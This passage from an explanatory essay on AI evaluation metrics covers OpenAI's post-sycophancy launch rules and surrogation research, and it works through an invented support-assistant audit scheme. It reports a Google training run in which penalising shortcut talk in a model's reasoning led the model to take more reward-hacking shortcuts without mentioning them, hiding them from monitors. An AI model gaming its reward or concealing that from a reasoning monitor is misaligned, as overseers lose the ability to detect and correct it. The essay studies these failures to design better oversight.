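OpenAI then promised to change its launch rules. Under the new rules, problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations.

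Blocking a launch because testers feel uneasy can delay a harmless update. OpenAI's accounts cover one update where the unease proved justified, and they don't give the number of harmless updates that also felt slightly off. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 7 of those and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 7 of their 25 warnings, or 28%, would then be right. Holding back all 25 updates would still be worthwhile if launching a harmful update did more than 18/7, or about 2.6, times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. That seems likely for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it may not be true of a small internal tool that staff can restore in minutes.

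### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

When a team finds that a system has been exploiting its score, penalising the behaviour that revealed the problem can make the next measurement worse, even though it is the obvious repair. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised shortcuts, which are ways of earning the training reward without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

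Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

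If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew and became harder to detect.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the rewards, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. The evidence is limited because Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, and had to infer shortcuts from features of the solutions.

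Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A model's openly stated plan to cheat helps people find the cheating, so the policy leaves the statement unpunished, even though this may feel perverse.

The support company could make a similar mistake with the rule suggested earlier, which rejects any version of the assistant that announces a refund missing from the payment records. Months of selection under this rule might favour vague answers such as "we've taken care of this", which a program can't check against the records. A safer repair would use the payment records to find customers who were owed a refund and didn't get one, and count each case as a failure whatever the answer said, so that the assistant couldn't improve the count by changing its wording.

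### When people mistake the measure for the goal

A team may also fail to respond because it no longer distinguishes the score from the goal. Researchers in management accounting call this *surrogation*. For example, a manager asked to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the satisfaction survey result *is* customer satisfaction. This differs from gaming a measure, because someone who games a measure knows it isn't the goal. A support team that confuses the two in this way might conclude from the experts' 60% that the experts are too strict.

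The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012), which tested how pay affects it. Managers tended to make decisions as if the measures were the strategy, even when maximising a measure worked against the strategy. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency. It persisted without such pay, and even when chasing the measure would have cost them money, so greed can't be the whole explanation.

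The same work found that incentive pay increased surrogation less when it was based on several measures of the same strategy than when it was based on one. A likely reason is that people who have to watch several imperfect measures find it harder to mistake any of them for the goal. Several scores may therefore help the people in a team even when they add little new information about the system, as in the benchmark comparisons.

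Choi, Hecht and Tayler propose that surrogation happens because people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, a team that can't easily tell whether it solved the customer's problem may look at the pass rate on the screen instead. A later experiment by Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) fits this explanation. Managers began to treat a measure as the goal simply because they had been shown it, even when they knew it counted no more than other measures towards their pay.

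Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found evidence of a second route to surrogation, in which people paid on one measure first distort their decisions to raise it and then come to believe that it matters more than it does. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. An AI team could easily copy this by having whoever proposes a change write a sentence or two on how it is supposed to help a customer. That would make it clear that "it sounds more certain" is a weak reason.

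Surrogation isn't always a mistake. In a field study of 27 managers, some executives had designed dashboards so that the managers below them would focus on the measures, and the managers believed that this improved performance. If a measure is good, people who follow it without thinking may do well. But the study recorded what managers believed about their performance, and surrogation could distort those beliefs.

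### Separate roles, fixed thresholds and pay

Organisations can try to prevent a bad response by putting someone other than the system's builders in charge of the score, setting rules before the results arrive, and not tying pay to the score. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and most of it comes from outside AI.

Separate ownership prevents people who need a higher score from changing how it is calculated, but, as with Amazon's book clusters, it does not correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. To correct such a score, its owner has to look for errors and be able to stop the work. OpenAI's testers looked for problems, but positive user feedback outweighed their doubts.

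Separation may also have a drawback. In a second study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation, but merely taking part in the discussion did not seem to have the same effect. The study was about choosing a strategy, not a measure, so applying it to AI teams is a guess. It suggests that the people building the assistant should help decide what "resolved" means, while someone else runs the judge and the audits. No experiment cited here compares AI teams that separate these roles with teams that don't.

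A team that fixes its thresholds in advance is less likely to explain away bad results. After months of work, almost any disappointing audit will seem flawed. The benefit is proven for statistical errors, because methods such as REUSE can limit false promotions only if the team sets the error budget beforehand. For human judgement, the argument rests mostly on common sense and cases such as GPT-4o. But a threshold can also become a target. In the week-long alignment runs described earlier, the winning versions only just met the limit on refusals.

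The case against tying rewards to the score has the best experimental support, since incentive pay increased surrogation in the 2012 study. But changing pay won't be enough, because people also fixate on measures that don't affect their pay. The support company could pay its team for finding errors in the judge, or for gains that an outside audit confirms. No experiment described here tested either scheme, and the second would give the team a reason to pressure the auditors.

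### A rule for the support team

The company could write its own rule before the next round of changes. In this version, invented like the rest of the example, a colleague outside the team owns the judge and runs an audit every month, and also whenever the score has risen 4 points since the last audit. Each time, experts who can see the payment records and later messages label 200 recent answers, drawn at random. Before the company announces a gain, they label 800, which gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

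The owner stops the optimisation if the judge's pass rate in an audit is 10 or more points above the experts' pass rate on the same answers. At the start of the example, it was 4 points above. The next table shows how often a single audit would set off this trigger if the assistant's true resolution rate stayed at 60%.

| Judge's score (invented example) | True gap between judge and experts | Chance that one audit sets off the trigger |
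|---|---|---|
| 64% | 4 points | 2% |
| 68% | 8 points | 29% |
| 72% | 12 points | 75% |
| 76% | 16 points | 96% |

If the company ran audits when the score reached 68% and 72%, it would have an 82% chance of stopping by the second audit. If nothing was wrong, monthly audits would cause at least one false alarm in about one year in five. A lower trigger would catch problems earlier but raise more false alarms, so the company has to choose the trigger before it knows which result it would prefer.

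Suppose the trigger goes off at 72%. The owner stops all changes chosen by the judge and orders another 200 labels. A second sample would repeat a false alarm only about one time in fifty, but it would also miss a real gap of 12 points about one time in four. In this case, the second sample shows the same gap, and the payment records confirm the experts' verdicts.

The company rolls the assistant back to its original wording, because the newer answers mislead customers and the labels show no gain that would justify keeping them. The team can resubmit individual changes with evidence from the payment records that they help. The company also tells anyone who received the 72% figure that the assistant resolves about 60% of requests, plus or minus 5 points, based on the 400 labels.

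The owner then gives the judge access to the payment records, tests it on 200 labels that were not used in the repair, and has it regrade the saved answers from the original version. Before any of this happened, the company set a rule that the judge's hit rate must exceed its false-pass rate by at least 50 points. With 200 labels, the company can measure that difference only to within about 11 points, so it needs more labels if the result is borderline. If the judge clearly fails, the company retires it and chooses between versions using expert labels alone, which makes small gains slow to confirm.
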